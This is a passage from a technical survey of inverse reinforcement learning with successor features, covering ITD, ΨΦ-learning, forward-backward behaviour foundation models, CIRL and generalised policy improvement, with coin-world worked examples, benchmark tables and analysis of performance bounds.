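- In Roundabout, a driving simulator, other cars leave by the first or second exit.
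- CoinGrid is a 7 × 7 grid with coins of three colours, in which some demonstrators collect red coins and others collect green ones.
- In FruitBot, the agent sees only the pixels of the screen and has to dodge obstacles while collecting some objects and avoiding others.

They compared ITD with cloning, with SQIL, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning, and with GAIL, an adversarial method. GAIL is the only one of the three that also infers an explicit reward. The table gives means and standard errors over three runs.

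| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| ITD | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |

ITD is clearly ahead only on Roundabout. Its lead over GAIL on CoinGrid is 0.04, about the same as the uncertainty in the difference. Cloning has the highest average on FruitBot, where no method reached 40% of the return possible under the true reward. Still, matching cloning and SQIL is a respectable result, because they learn a policy directly, while ITD has to recover a reward and then train on it. The three baselines also received labels identifying the task each demonstration came from.

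All the methods in the table learned from expert demonstrations, so these results provide little evidence about demonstrators of mixed quality. The general description of FruitBot does list one demonstrator that picks actions at random. ITD can model such an agent with a preference vector of zero, which makes every action equally likely.

The test also cannot detect shaping, since a shaped reward trains the same optimal policy as the original in the environment where the learner found it. To see whether ITD had found sensible features, Filos and colleagues plotted its four CoinGrid features over the squares of the grid. One feature was most active on red coins, another on green and a third on yellow, and the fourth also responded to yellow. Weighted sums of them can therefore represent a liking or dislike for any of the colours. The yellow feature is a little surprising, because the demonstrators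 were collecting red or green coins. The plots don't show whether it reflects the way they avoided yellow ones. The plots are good evidence that the features correspond to meaningful objects, but they come from a small world where rewards depend on coloured squares.

When Filos and colleagues varied the number of features, performance suffered with too few, because the features could not express all the ways in which the demonstrators' rewards differed. Medium and large numbers worked about equally well, which Filos and colleagues attribute to the L1 penalty.

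They also tested how well ITD predicts the actions of drivers in Roundabout, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest. When ITD learned from recordings alone, its accuracy was a little over 80%, similar to cloning's. ITD's extra structure didn't noticeably improve its predictions, but it gave the learner a separate account of each driver's goal.

### More demonstrators, continuous actions and interaction

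ITD requires each trajectory to be labelled with its demonstrator, because it fits ψ_k and w_k separately for each one. If a car lost track of another driver and detected them again later, it would have to treat the two recordings as coming from different drivers, or match them using one of the clustering methods described earlier.

The number of parameters also grows linearly with the number of demonstrators. In CoinGrid, each new demonstrator adds only four preference weights, but also two networks for its successor features. Filos and colleagues suggest replacing the separate networks for each demonstrator with a single network that takes the demonstrator's preferences as an input.

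*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the computation by assuming that each demonstrator's table of log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the same k basis tables. If the learner has enough information to fix the potential, as we did by setting the rewards of R and "back" to zero, the reward depends linearly on the log-probabilities. The learner can then solve for a reward once per basis table and combine the results for each demonstrator using that demonstrator's weights. In the experiments, running time grew as N^0.21, where N is the number of demonstrators, so doubling N adds about 16%. With 128 demonstrators, the method was up to 13 times as fast as running a comparable method separately for each.

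This assumption differs from ITD's, which restricts rewards to weighted sums of shared features but does not restrict policies in this way. Two features can describe every coin collector's reward, but action values also depend on where each collector will go next, so the collectors' log-probabilities may not be combinations of two tables. Pooling recordings helps most when the demonstrators' policies share a few underlying patterns.

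The softmax in ITD requires a sum over every possible action, which is practical only when there are few actions. In Roundabout, Filos and colleagues grouped the continuous controls of a driving model into six actions. ITD also treats the other drivers as part of the environment. But a driver who brakes near a junction may prefer to go slowly or may expect another car to pull out.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends ITD to both cases. Each agent's successor features average over what the other agents might do, so an action gets credit for its expected consequences. The learner needs no separate model of the other agents because their recorded actions provide samples for this average. However, the method assumes that each agent correctly predicts how the others behave and is soft-optimal given those predictions. If an agent brakes because it wrongly expects a car to pull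 out, the learner would infer that the agent prefers braking.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues replace the cloning loss with a comparison between the recorded action and K alternatives:

−log [exp(q⁺) / (exp(q⁺) + Σ exp(q⁻))],

where q⁺ is the value ψ·w of the recorded action, and the sum runs over the values q⁻ of the alternatives. They draw the alternatives from actions that the same agent took elsewhere in the recordings. This has a side effect that resembles the problem with reference policies in loop-free recovery. With enough data, the loss is lowest when q equals the logarithm of how much more often the agent takes an action in this state than it does overall, plus a constant for the state. If a mouse turns left twice as often as right everywhere, the alternatives contain twice as many left turns too, and the learner infers no preference for turning left.

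Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated two-player games. In Simple Spread, the players cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep the other player from a target. In Gems, the players can collect gems separately for 1 point each or cooperate on one worth 6. The table gives the correlation between the inferred and true rewards in the versions with discrete actions, for their method and two other multi-agent methods.

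| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, adversary | Simple Push, other player | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With continuous actions, MA-UITD's correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push to 0.83 in Simple Spread. The results are encouraging for ITD's general approach, but the comparison did not include ITD itself. They also show that a method can imitate an expert well without recovering the expert's reward. MAMQL's policy for the adversary's opponent earned −7.44, close to the expert's −7.23, even though the reward it inferred for that player was uncorrelated with the true one.

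The method has also been useful outside simulations, where nobody knows the true reward. In one experiment, pairs of mice had to go to the same zone to be rewarded, and one mouse usually led while the other followed. Zhang and colleagues restricted the features to each mouse's position and the distance between the two mice. Across five pairs, they inferred that followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026).

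A follower may simply enjoy company, but closeness also helped it earn the reward, since a mouse that arrived alone got nothing. The inferred reward is the sum of three components, one for each mouse's position and one for the distance between them, so it cannot directly represent the rule that both must be in the same zone. A follower that cared only about this rule, and relied on its partner to find the zone, might therefore appear to value closeness for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a reward compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true one, and advise caution about rewards in states that the animals rarely visited.

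## Learning the features before the demonstrators are seen

The quality of ITD's features is limited by how accurately it models the demonstrators' competence. A learner that can practise in the environment, or that has many old recordings, can instead learn features before it sees the demonstrators it will model. It then only has to fit a short preference vector to each demonstrator.

Learning the features first saves a lot of data. In the coin world, a learner that already has the red and green features has to fit only two numbers for each new demonstrator, while ITD also has to fit that demonstrator's successor features. Demonstrator C's two action frequencies are enough to determine both numbers, because known features rule out potential shaping in this world.

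However, the features have to cover what the demonstrator cares about. Suppose the learner has only practised with red coins and has a single feature for them. It then sees B take R at S and "on" at M. It can explain R only by inferring that B dislikes red coins. It cannot explain "on", since B would not pick up a red coin after either action.

### Practising on tasks with known rewards

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, give the learner a set of practice tasks that share one environment but pay different rewards. During practice, their method, BASIS, learns features φ and successor features ψ that all the tasks share, and a preference vector w for each task. It uses three losses:

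1. A Q-learning loss makes ψ·w predict the learner's future reward on the current task, with a bonus for acting randomly.
2. A reward loss makes φ·w equal the reward the learner has just received.
3. A temporal difference loss makes ψ the discounted total of φ. It has the same form as ITD's, but leaves φ alone and adjusts ψ.

The reward loss removes an ambiguity that ITD cannot. A shaped feature map that implied a reward of 1.8 for R would contradict the reward of zero the learner received when it tried R.

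To infer a new demonstrator's goal, BASIS freezes φ and starts w at the average of the practice tasks' vectors. It then adjusts w and ψ to reduce the cloning loss and the temporal difference loss. The shared ψ is only a starting point, because successor features depend on the policy.

BASIS practices without demonstrators, so it needs a near-optimal one only when it infers the goal. At that stage it assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal. The learner's skill affects how good a starting point ψ is, but the reward loss works even if the learner plays badly.

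Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a grid world with coloured fruit and in two driving simulators, Highway and Roundabout. In the grid, each practice task rewarded one kind of fruit, and the new expert had an 80% preference for red, 20% for orange and none for green. In the simulators, the practice tasks used different combinations of target speed, following distance and lane, and the expert had a new combination.

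Their main claim is that BASIS infers rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories. In the fruit grid, its reward predictions were best after 100 demonstrations, when they were already better than the other methods' predictions after 1,000. On Highway, one demonstration was enough. BASIS was less successful at matching the expert's behaviour. In the fruit grid, the learner's return was still 15 below the expert's 40 after 10,000 demonstrations. This was still the smallest gap of any method they tested, including IQ-Learn, and BASIS overtook the others' final results with less than a third of the data.

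Practice accounted for only part of this advantage. A version with only cloning and successor features still matched or beat the three rival methods in the fruit grid and on Highway, but did poorly in the more complex Roundabout. Practice also requires someone to design tasks relevant to the demonstrator, a limitation Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning from recordings of mixed quality

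Sometimes a learner has no practice tasks, only a collection of videos. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023) learn from sequences of states without actions or rewards. They train an intention-conditioned value function V(s, s₊, z), which is the expected discounted number of visits to state s₊ by an agent that starts at s and acts optimally for the intention z. An intention can be any reward that depends on the state. In their experiments, each intention is to reach a particular state from the recordings.

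If another agent has the reward r, the value to it of this behaviour is Σ r(s₊)V(s, s₊, z), summed over all outcomes s₊. The model has the form

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊).

φ and ψ have different meanings here than in earlier sections, where they were the features and successor features. φ(s) is a vector that describes the current state, ψ(s₊) is a vector that describes the outcome, and T(z) is a square matrix that describes how an agent with intention z gets from one to the other. The form is exact if the vectors are long enough, because φ(s) and ψ(s₊) can then each have a 1 in their own state's position and zeros elsewhere, and T(z) can be the full table of expected visits. The learned vectors are much shorter.

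Their Proposition 1 shows why φ is useful for later tasks. Suppose that, for each intention, the model's squared errors add up to at most ε over all pairs of states. Then for every reward r and intention z there is a vector θ such that

Σ (V_r(s) − φ(s)·θ)² ≤ ε · Σ r(s₊)²,

where V_r(s) is the true value, under r, of acting on z from s. The proof sets θ = T(z) Σ r(s₊)ψ(s₊). The error at s is then the sum of the model's errors for each outcome, each multiplied by r(s₊). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most Σ r(s₊)² times the sum of the squared model errors at s. Adding over all s gives the bound. To represent the value of a new task, a learner that has φ only needs to find θ. This holds for the intentions that the model covers.

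To train the model, the learner draws a recorded step from s to s′, an outcome s₊ and an intention z. It first computes the step's advantage,

A = r_z(s) + γV_z(s′) − V_z(s),

where r_z is the reward for intention z and V_z(s) is the model's estimate of the total reward an agent can get from s by pursuing z. The advantage is positive if the step went better than expected for that intention. The learner then moves V(s, s₊, z) towards γV(s′, s₊, z), plus 1 if s is itself the outcome. This is an expectile update: the squared error has weight α if the advantage is at least zero and 1 − α if it is negative, with α between 0.5 and 1.

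Suppose holding either a red or a green coin is a final state in the coin world, and half the recorded steps from S lead to the red coin and half to M. For an agent that wants green, M is worth 0.9, so a step to M is worth 0.81 and a step to the red coin is worth 0. With α = 0.5, the estimate for S is the plain average, 0.405. It rises to 0.73 with α = 0.9 and approaches the correct value of 0.81 as α approaches 1. For an agent that wants red, the two steps swap weights.

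Recordings of mixed quality can therefore be useful. A step from S to M shows how to get closer to the green coin, whether B took it on the way there or A took it by mistake. Pre-training needs coverage rather than near-optimal behavior. If nobody ever walks from S to M, the learner cannot discover that an agent at S can reach the green coin.

Without recorded actions, the learner cannot average over the possible results of one action. It evaluates each step by where it happened to lead, so it overestimates values when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a state offers only one action, which yields a coin half the time and nothing otherwise. Its true value is 0.45, but with α = 0.9 the estimate is 0.81, because the lucky steps have nine times the weight. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism bias in stochastic environments, but they did not find it a major problem in their experiments.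 They point to more complicated methods that correct it.

In one set of experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The learner first trained on a million frames without actions or rewards, then on 250,000 steps that included both. The table gives average scores over five runs, with two datasets for each maze. RLV, a rival method, estimates the missing actions and rewards.

| Pre-training | Medium maze, diverse | Medium maze, play | Large maze, diverse | Large maze, play |
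|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RLV | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Intention-conditioned values | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| True labels for all frames | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

RLV matched the intention-conditioned model on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, where the videos showed agents with different bodies from the learner's, RLV failed completely, while the intention-conditioned model still produced useful features. With about 90 minutes of YouTube video and 30 minutes of labelled play per Atari game, the intention-conditioned model also beat the other methods by large margins on three games out of four.

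All these experiments trained new agents on known rewards. Ghosh and colleagues did not use the model to infer what a particular demonstrator wanted. A learner could do this by searching for the intention under which the demonstrator's steps have the highest advantages, but this would assume that the demonstrator is near-optimal.

### One vector for each policy

Forward-backward models also learn a policy for every intention in advance. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) pre-train one such model for each environment on data from an agent that explores without a task. The model consists of a forward network F(s,a,z), a backward network B(s) and a policy π_z for every vector z. Training makes F(s,a,z)·B(s₊) match how often π_z will visit s₊ after action a in state s, relative to how common s₊ is in the training data. The policy π_z learns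 to choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

F(s,a,z) gives the successor features of π_z for features that are a linear transformation of B, with z as the preference vector. For a known reward r, the right z is the average of r(s)B(s) over the training data. If the model were exact, π_z would then be optimal for r. For models with a limited number of features, *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, least squares recovers it exactly and the matching policy is optimal.

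When there is a demonstration instead of a reward, Pirotta and colleagues choose z in several ways:

- Averaging sets z to the average of B(s) over the states in the demonstration. This treats a state as more rewarding the more often the demonstrator visited it, relative to the training data.
- Cloning searches for the z whose policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability.
- Feature matching searches for the z whose successor features match the discounted totals along the recording.
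- Goal tracking changes z at every step, always heading for the state that the demonstrator reached ten steps later.

They tested these methods on 21 tasks in four simulated environments, with one demonstration per task from an agent trained on the true reward. The table compares two of these methods with three that train from scratch for each demonstration. TD3-IL and DemoDICE are offline reinforcement learning methods.

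| Method | Share of expert's return | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 31% | 3 h 14 min |
| TD3-IL | 70% | 7 h 3 min |
| DemoDICE | 12% | 12 h 59 min |
| Forward-backward, cloning | 68% | 1 min |
| Forward-backward, averaging | 69% | under 5 s |

Goal tracking did best, at 77%, while feature matching reached 51%. The times exclude pre-training, so the time saved depends on having many demonstrations to imitate in the same environment.

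Cloning improved from 31% to 68% because the search over z is limited to policies that are approximately optimal for some reward. One demonstration is often enough to identify a good policy among them. But if a demonstrator makes systematic mistakes, the search may return a policy that is optimal for a different goal. The pre-training data can come from undirected exploration, so the demonstrators' near-optimality matters only when the learner infers z.

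Goal tracking does not need it even then, because the method follows the demonstrator's path, mistakes included. Pirotta and colleagues used goal tracking to copy sequences of yoga poses that no single policy could reproduce, but it does not give the learner a policy to use beyond the recorded path. The other methods do, but errors in the pre-trained model may keep them from optimal performance even with unlimited demonstrations.

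Forward-backward imitation also assumes that the environment has not changed since pre-training. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) relax this assumption without retraining the model. They choose the z that minimises the worst-case imitation loss over all transition probabilities within a set distance of the original ones. They report substantial gains over ordinary forward-backward imitation in three simulated environments with altered dynamics.

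Undirected exploration works less well for complicated bodies. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that forward-backward models had previously worked only on toy problems and relatively simple locomotion. A humanoid that moves at random mostly falls over, so *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings of human movement to the learner's own practice. Each recording is assigned a vector z, the average of B over its states. A discriminator network learns to tell the recordings from the learner's behaviour under the same z, and the learner gets extra reward for movements that resemble the recordings.

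Tirinzoni and colleagues note that the recordings, which contain no actions, include noise and generally do not come from "purposeful" policies. Pre-training therefore does not require the recordings to be near-optimal for any reward. But it does steer the learner towards the behaviour they show, so if most of them showed people stumbling, the learner would learn to stumble. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a humanoid with 23 actuated body parts. It can follow a recorded motion, reach a pose or pursue a new reward without further training, and Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it is competitive with methods trained for each task.

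### Telling the goal from the route

Averaging B over a recording assumes that the demonstrator wanted to be where it spent its time. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, give an example with two states in which this fails. In the first state, one action stays put and the other moves to the second state with probability 1/2. The second state is permanent. A demonstrator who always tries to move spends a share

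(1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2)

of its discounted time in the first state. With γ = 0.5 this is two thirds, so averaging makes the first state look more rewarding, and the learner's policy stays there for ever.

The example works only if γ is below 2/3, which is lower than most learners use. But the same problem can arise with a higher γ if the goal is harder to reach. If the move succeeds only one time in ten, the demonstrator spends 53% of its discounted time in the first state even with γ = 0.9. Pirotta and colleagues average over recorded states without discounting, so their version would make this mistake only if the recording ended too soon after the demonstrator arrived. Their cloning method would avoid it, because the recorded actions show the demonstrator trying to leave.

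Wantlin and colleagues' method, CIRL, infers a single goal state and allows for how hard each goal is to reach. If demonstrators are soft-optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, the probability that a demonstration τ was aimed at goal g is proportional to

p(g) · exp(Σ r_g(s,a)) / Z_g.

Here p(g) is the probability of the goal before the learner sees the demonstration, and the sum is the reward the demonstration would earn if g were the goal. Z_g, the partition function, is large when trajectories generally earn a lot of reward under g. Dividing by it corrects for goals an agent would often reach anyway. For instance, drivers heading for any exit spend time on the motorway, so being on the motorway is weak evidence that it is their goal. Taking a rarely used exit is much stronger evidence of a goal.

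Z_g is difficult to calculate, so CIRL learns the correction from practice. The learner repeatedly picks a goal from the states it has visited least, tries to reach it, and trains a network to predict the goal from the attempt. These attempts include the long approaches that difficult goals require, so the network learns to account for them. The network makes a separate prediction from each state and action, and the learner multiplies these predictions together. Given a single demonstration, the learner infers the goal and follows its own policy for reaching it, with no further training.

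Pre-training uses no demonstrators, but the learner must itself become near-optimal, because it learns what pursuing each goal looks like from its own attempts. During inference, it assumes that the demonstrator pursues goals in the same near-optimal way, so it could infer the wrong goal if the demonstrator is much less skilled.

Wantlin and colleagues report that CIRL imitated experts better than forward-backward models on simulated tasks with a reaching arm, a pushing arm and a four-legged robot. This held even when they trained a forward-backward model on 2,000 expert trajectories. However, the experts came from the same family of algorithms as CIRL, which may have made their behavior easier to interpret with CIRL, and the experiments used only one random seed to train each type of policy.

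Wantlin and colleagues also tested experts whose rewards did not specify a goal state, using four-legged robots trained to run forward, jump or flip. CIRL came closer to matching these experts than the forward-backward model did, but only once the goal included the torso's position and velocity. Users of CIRL therefore need to know which quantities might matter to the demonstrator. Even then, one goal state cannot describe every reward, and they suggest future work could represent behaviour with several sub-goals.

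## Using the recovered successor features on a new task

A learner can use the demonstrators' successor features to pursue its own goal, which often differs from theirs. For an agent with preferences w, the dot product ψ_k(s,a)·w is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving like demonstrator k. For example, a car heading for the third exit of a roundabout can calculate how well it would do if it drove like a demonstrator who takes the second exit.

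Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn these values into a policy, a step they call generalised policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the learner computes the value of every action under every known policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax_a max_k ψ_k(s,a)·w.

The agent chooses which demonstrator to follow in each state, so it can switch from one to another during a task. With successor features, this takes little computation because a new goal requires only new dot products.

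### Why GPI does at least as well as every demonstrator

Suppose the values are exact. Let Q_k be the value of demonstrator k's policy under the learner's reward r, and let Q_max(s,a) be the largest Q_k(s,a) over all the demonstrators. Then for every k,

r(s,a) + γ · E[max_b Q_max(s′,b)] ≥ r(s,a) + γ · E[Q_k(s′,a′)] = Q_k(s,a),

where a′ is demonstrator k's action in s′. The inequality holds because the best action under the best policy is worth at least as much as whatever k would do. Since it holds for every k, the left side is at least Q_max(s,a).

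The GPI policy takes the action b that achieves the maximum. The left side is therefore the value of taking a, following GPI for one step and then following whichever demonstrator had the highest value for that step. Applying the same inequality at later states shows that each additional step of GPI leaves this value at least as high. After n steps, the part that depends on a demonstrator has a weight of about γⁿ. In the limit, the value becomes that of the GPI policy itself, which is therefore at least Q_max(s,a) for every state and action.

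### Two new goals in the coin world

Suppose the learner knows the successor features of A and B, and its preferences are either (0.5,1) or (−1,−1). The table gives the value of each action if the learner afterwards behaves like A or like B.

| State and action | (0.5, 1), then A | (0.5, 1), then B | (−1, −1), then A | (−1, −1), then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, L | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| S, R | 0.405 | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.9 |
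| M, on | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| M, back | 0.45 | 0.81 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

With preferences of (0.5,1), the learner takes R at S and "on" at M, and gets the green coin for a return of 0.9. This is what B does, and it is the best possible policy. A's behaviour would earn 0.5.

With preferences of (−1,−1), the learner is penalised for picking up either coin. At S it takes R, because A would then return to S before picking up a coin. At M it takes "back", because B would then return to M before picking one up. The learner therefore moves between S and M forever and gets a return of 0, whereas starting from S, A's behaviour would earn −1 and B's −0.9. The successor features of two demonstrators that always pick up a coin are thus enough to work out how to avoid one.

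GPI does not always find the best policy. If the learner knew only A's successor features, it would take L with preferences of (0.5,1) and earn 0.5. It would value R at only 0.405 because A would turn round at M, even though the learner itself could go on from there. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of GPI's error to this limited choice of policies, and describes an error as unavoidable unless the set contains an optimal policy for the new reward. The second claim is too strong, since GPI finds the best policy for (−1,−1) even though neither A nor B is optimal for it.

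### ΨΦ-learning

Filos and colleagues combine GPI with ITD, which infers the demonstrators' successor features from their behaviour. In the resulting algorithm, ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "sci-fi"), the learner acts in the environment and receives its own rewards, but still never sees the demonstrators' rewards. It goes through five steps, repeating the first two at every time step and the other three after each episode:

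1. Find its own preference vector by regression, choosing the w that brings φ(s,a)·w closest to the rewards it has received.
2. Act by the GPI rule, using its own successor features as well as the demonstrators', and store the experience. If other agents are acting nearby, the learner can add their actions to the recordings.
3. Run ITD on the recordings to update φ and each demonstrator's ψ_k and w_k.
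4. Adjust φ so that φ·w predicts the learner's rewards better.
5. Adjust the learner's own ψ with two losses. A Q-learning loss moves ψ(s,a)·w towards r + γ · max ψ(s′,a′)·w, and a temporal difference loss makes ψ the discounted total of φ.

The demonstrators influence which actions the learner tries and which features it learns, but the Q-learning target contains only the learner's own successor features. If the demonstrators' behaviour is useless for the learner's goal, and the learner estimates its value accurately, the maximum in step 2 will increasingly come from the learner's own successor features. The algorithm then behaves like ordinary Q-learning.

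Step 4 partly compensates for the fact that ITD can't rule out potential shaping. In the example from the section on ITD, the shaped features are (1,0) for L, (1.8,0) for R, (−2,1) for "on" and (−2,0) for "back". Shaping does not affect GPI's choices for a given w, because it subtracts the same vector from every demonstrator's successor features in a state. But it can make the regression in step 1 produce the wrong w. A learner that gets a reward of 1 for red coins, and has tried all four actions equally often, would fit a w of about (0.12,0.24) and go for green coins. No w fits its rewards well, so step 4 would start to correct the features. If the learner wanted green coins instead, step 4 would leave the features unchanged, since (0,1) fits its rewards perfectly. The shaping would remain in the red feature and could mislead the learner if its goal later changed.

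### One overestimate can mislead the learner

GPI takes the highest of many estimates, so one estimate that is much too high can determine what the learner does. With preferences of (1,0.8), GPI should take L at S for a return of 1. But A never takes R, and A's preference vector of (1,0) ignores green coins, so neither of ITD's losses limits the green entry in A's ψ(S,R). Suppose ITD estimates ψ(S,R) as (0,2) instead of (0.81,0). R then appears to be worth 1.6, so the learner goes to M. There, "back" is worth 0.9 and "on" only 0.8, so the learner returns to S and chooses R again. It repeats this loop forever and gets nothing, although copying A would earn 1.

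Barreto and colleagues prove that if no value estimate is wrong by more than ε, the GPI policy falls short of the best policy in the set by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that bound is 20ε. To stop an overestimate from misleading the learner indefinitely, they keep updating whichever successor features determined the last action. ΨΦ-learning trains the demonstrators' successor features only on their recordings, so it doesn't update them in this way.

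Filos and colleagues instead use two networks for each set of successor features and act on a pessimistic estimate of the value. Networks that start from different random parameters tend to disagree where there is little data, so using the lower value removes many overestimates, but it cannot remove an error that both networks make. Each additional demonstrator also adds an estimate to the maximum, and that estimate could be too high. *Predictive representations* describes a similar bias in Q-learning, which also takes a maximum, and notes that the bias is worst in states the agent has explored little.

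### How far GPI can fall short of the best policy

The GPI theorem compares the learner with its demonstrators, who may all be bad at the new task. Filos and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares it with the best possible policy. Let w′ be the learner's preference vector and w_j that of any demonstrator. The appendix states that

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [φ_max·‖w_j − w′‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖·δ_Ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ)],

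where Q* is the value of the best policy and Q^π that of the GPI policy. The four terms in the brackets have separate meanings:

- φ_max·‖w_j − w′‖ is the distance between the two goals multiplied by the length of the longest feature vector. The bound holds for every demonstrator, so the nearest one gives the lowest limit.
- 2δ_r allows for rewards that are not exactly weighted sums of the features. The largest such error is δ_r, and it counts once for the learner's reward and once for the demonstrator's.
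- ‖w′‖·δ_Ψ is the error in the successor features, multiplied by the length of the learner's preference vector.
- δ_r/(1 − γ) is the effect of the reward error on the estimated values, where it builds up over all future steps.

The proof extends one by Barreto and colleagues. If two reward functions differ by at most δ at every step, any policy's values under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). When the policy that is optimal for w_j is used for w′, the best achievable value may be up to δ/(1 − γ) higher than under w_j, and the policy's own value may be up to δ/(1 − γ) lower, so the policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The first two terms in the brackets bound δ. The last two bound ε, the error in the value estimates, which can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ) to GPI's shortfall.

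The bound is very loose in practice. With preferences of (0.5,1) in the coin world, the nearest demonstrator is B, at a distance of 0.5. Even with no estimation errors, the bound on the loss is 10, although the best return is 1 and GPI loses nothing. A reward error of 0.01 would add 2.4 to the bound. Filos and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 for FruitBot, which makes the factor in front of the brackets 2,000. They used a discount of 1 for Highway, for which there is no finite bound. The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a prediction of performance.

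Distance can also be misleading, because the goal depends only on the direction of w_k. A red-coin collector with a vector of (10,0) has the same goal as a learner with (1,0), but the distance between them is 9, so we should rescale the demonstrator's vector before measuring the distance.

Both theorems also assume that the learner acts in the same environment as the demonstrators. Successor features describe where a policy leads, so they would be wrong for a learner whose car has weaker brakes than the demonstrators' car. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the guarantee to tasks with different transition probabilities by adding a term for the mismatch.

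### What the guarantees require of the demonstrators

The GPI theorem holds for any set of policies, however bad. Suppose a demonstrator in the coin world picks actions at random. At S, a learner with preferences (0.5, 1) would value R at 0.69 and L at 0.5, assuming it followed this demonstrator afterwards. At M, it would value "on" at 1 and "back" at 0.54. GPI would therefore choose R and then "on", reaching the green coin for a return of 0.9, while the random demonstrator averages 0.60 from S. For this goal, the random demonstrator alone is more useful than A alone, because A always turns back at M.

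Theorem 2, on the other hand, assumes that each demonstrator's policy is optimal for its own reward. Suppose a demonstrator has preferences of (1,0.1) but behaves like B, always going for the green coin. A learner with the same preferences and exact successor features is at a distance of zero, so Theorem 2 would guarantee it an optimal policy. But at M the learner would value "on" at 0.1 and "back" at 0.081, because after going back the demonstrator would return to M for the green coin. The learner would therefore take the green coin for 0.1 and miss the 0.9 available from the red one. The GPI theorem still holds, because the learner does no worse than its demonstrator.

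Extending Theorem 2 to imperfect demonstrators adds only one term to its bound. The proof uses optimality only to establish that demonstrator j achieves the best possible value under its own reward. If j falls short of that value by at most g from every state and action, the bound rises by g. This must include states and actions that the demonstrator rarely reaches, because the learner may start there.

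This matters for ΨΦ-learning because ITD assumes that demonstrators are soft-optimal, which means they sometimes choose suboptimal actions. Theorem 2 requires optimal demonstrators, and soft-optimal ones meet that requirement only where every action is equally good. The GPI theorem doesn't require optimal demonstrators, but it does require accurate successor features, and a demonstrator that violates ITD's assumptions may make them less accurate.

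### Experiments with relevant and irrelevant demonstrators

Filos and colleagues tested whether demonstrations speed up learning on Highway, where the learner can see what the five nearest cars do. It had to drive safely around them and reach its own goal. They compared ΨΦ-learning with cloning, SQIL, ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN), and a version of DQN that also learns to predict the other drivers' actions. There were three scenarios:

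- When the other drivers had the same goal as the learner, cloning and SQIL learned fastest. ΨΦ-learning was competitive with them and beat both versions of DQN.
- When the other cars stood still and the learner had to accelerate and reach a particular lane, cloning and SQIL did badly. The two versions of DQN did best, and ΨΦ-learning performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When all the drivers differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, ΨΦ-learning clearly did best.

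The third scenario is the closest to real traffic, and the second shows that ΨΦ-learning can ignore unhelpful behaviour. However, these scenarios varied the demonstrators' goals but not their skill. The other cars followed scripted policies that were near-optimal for their goals, and staying parked is optimal for a car whose goal is to stand still.

The FruitBot experiment comes closer to testing skill. The learner watched three agents play: one collected both fruit and other objects, one collected the other objects and avoided fruit, and the third acted at random. ΨΦ-learning did better than cloning, SQIL, and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with or without an added cloning loss. This shows that the learner can still learn when one of its three demonstrators acts at random. Filos and colleagues report no comparison without the random agent, so we can't tell whether it slowed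 the learner down or helped it.

The learning curves for Highway and FruitBot are averages over only three runs. The experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from GPI, because no baseline used successor features without demonstrations or used ITD's features without copying demonstrators through GPI.

### Own experience improves predictions about others

Learning from its own rewards also helped the learner predict the demonstrators' actions. With ITD alone, its accuracy on held-out data from Roundabout was roughly the same as cloning's, a little over 80%. When the learner also drove and updated the shared features from its own rewards, accuracy rose to about 95%. Its predictions stayed largely accurate even though Filos and colleagues changed its task several times during training.

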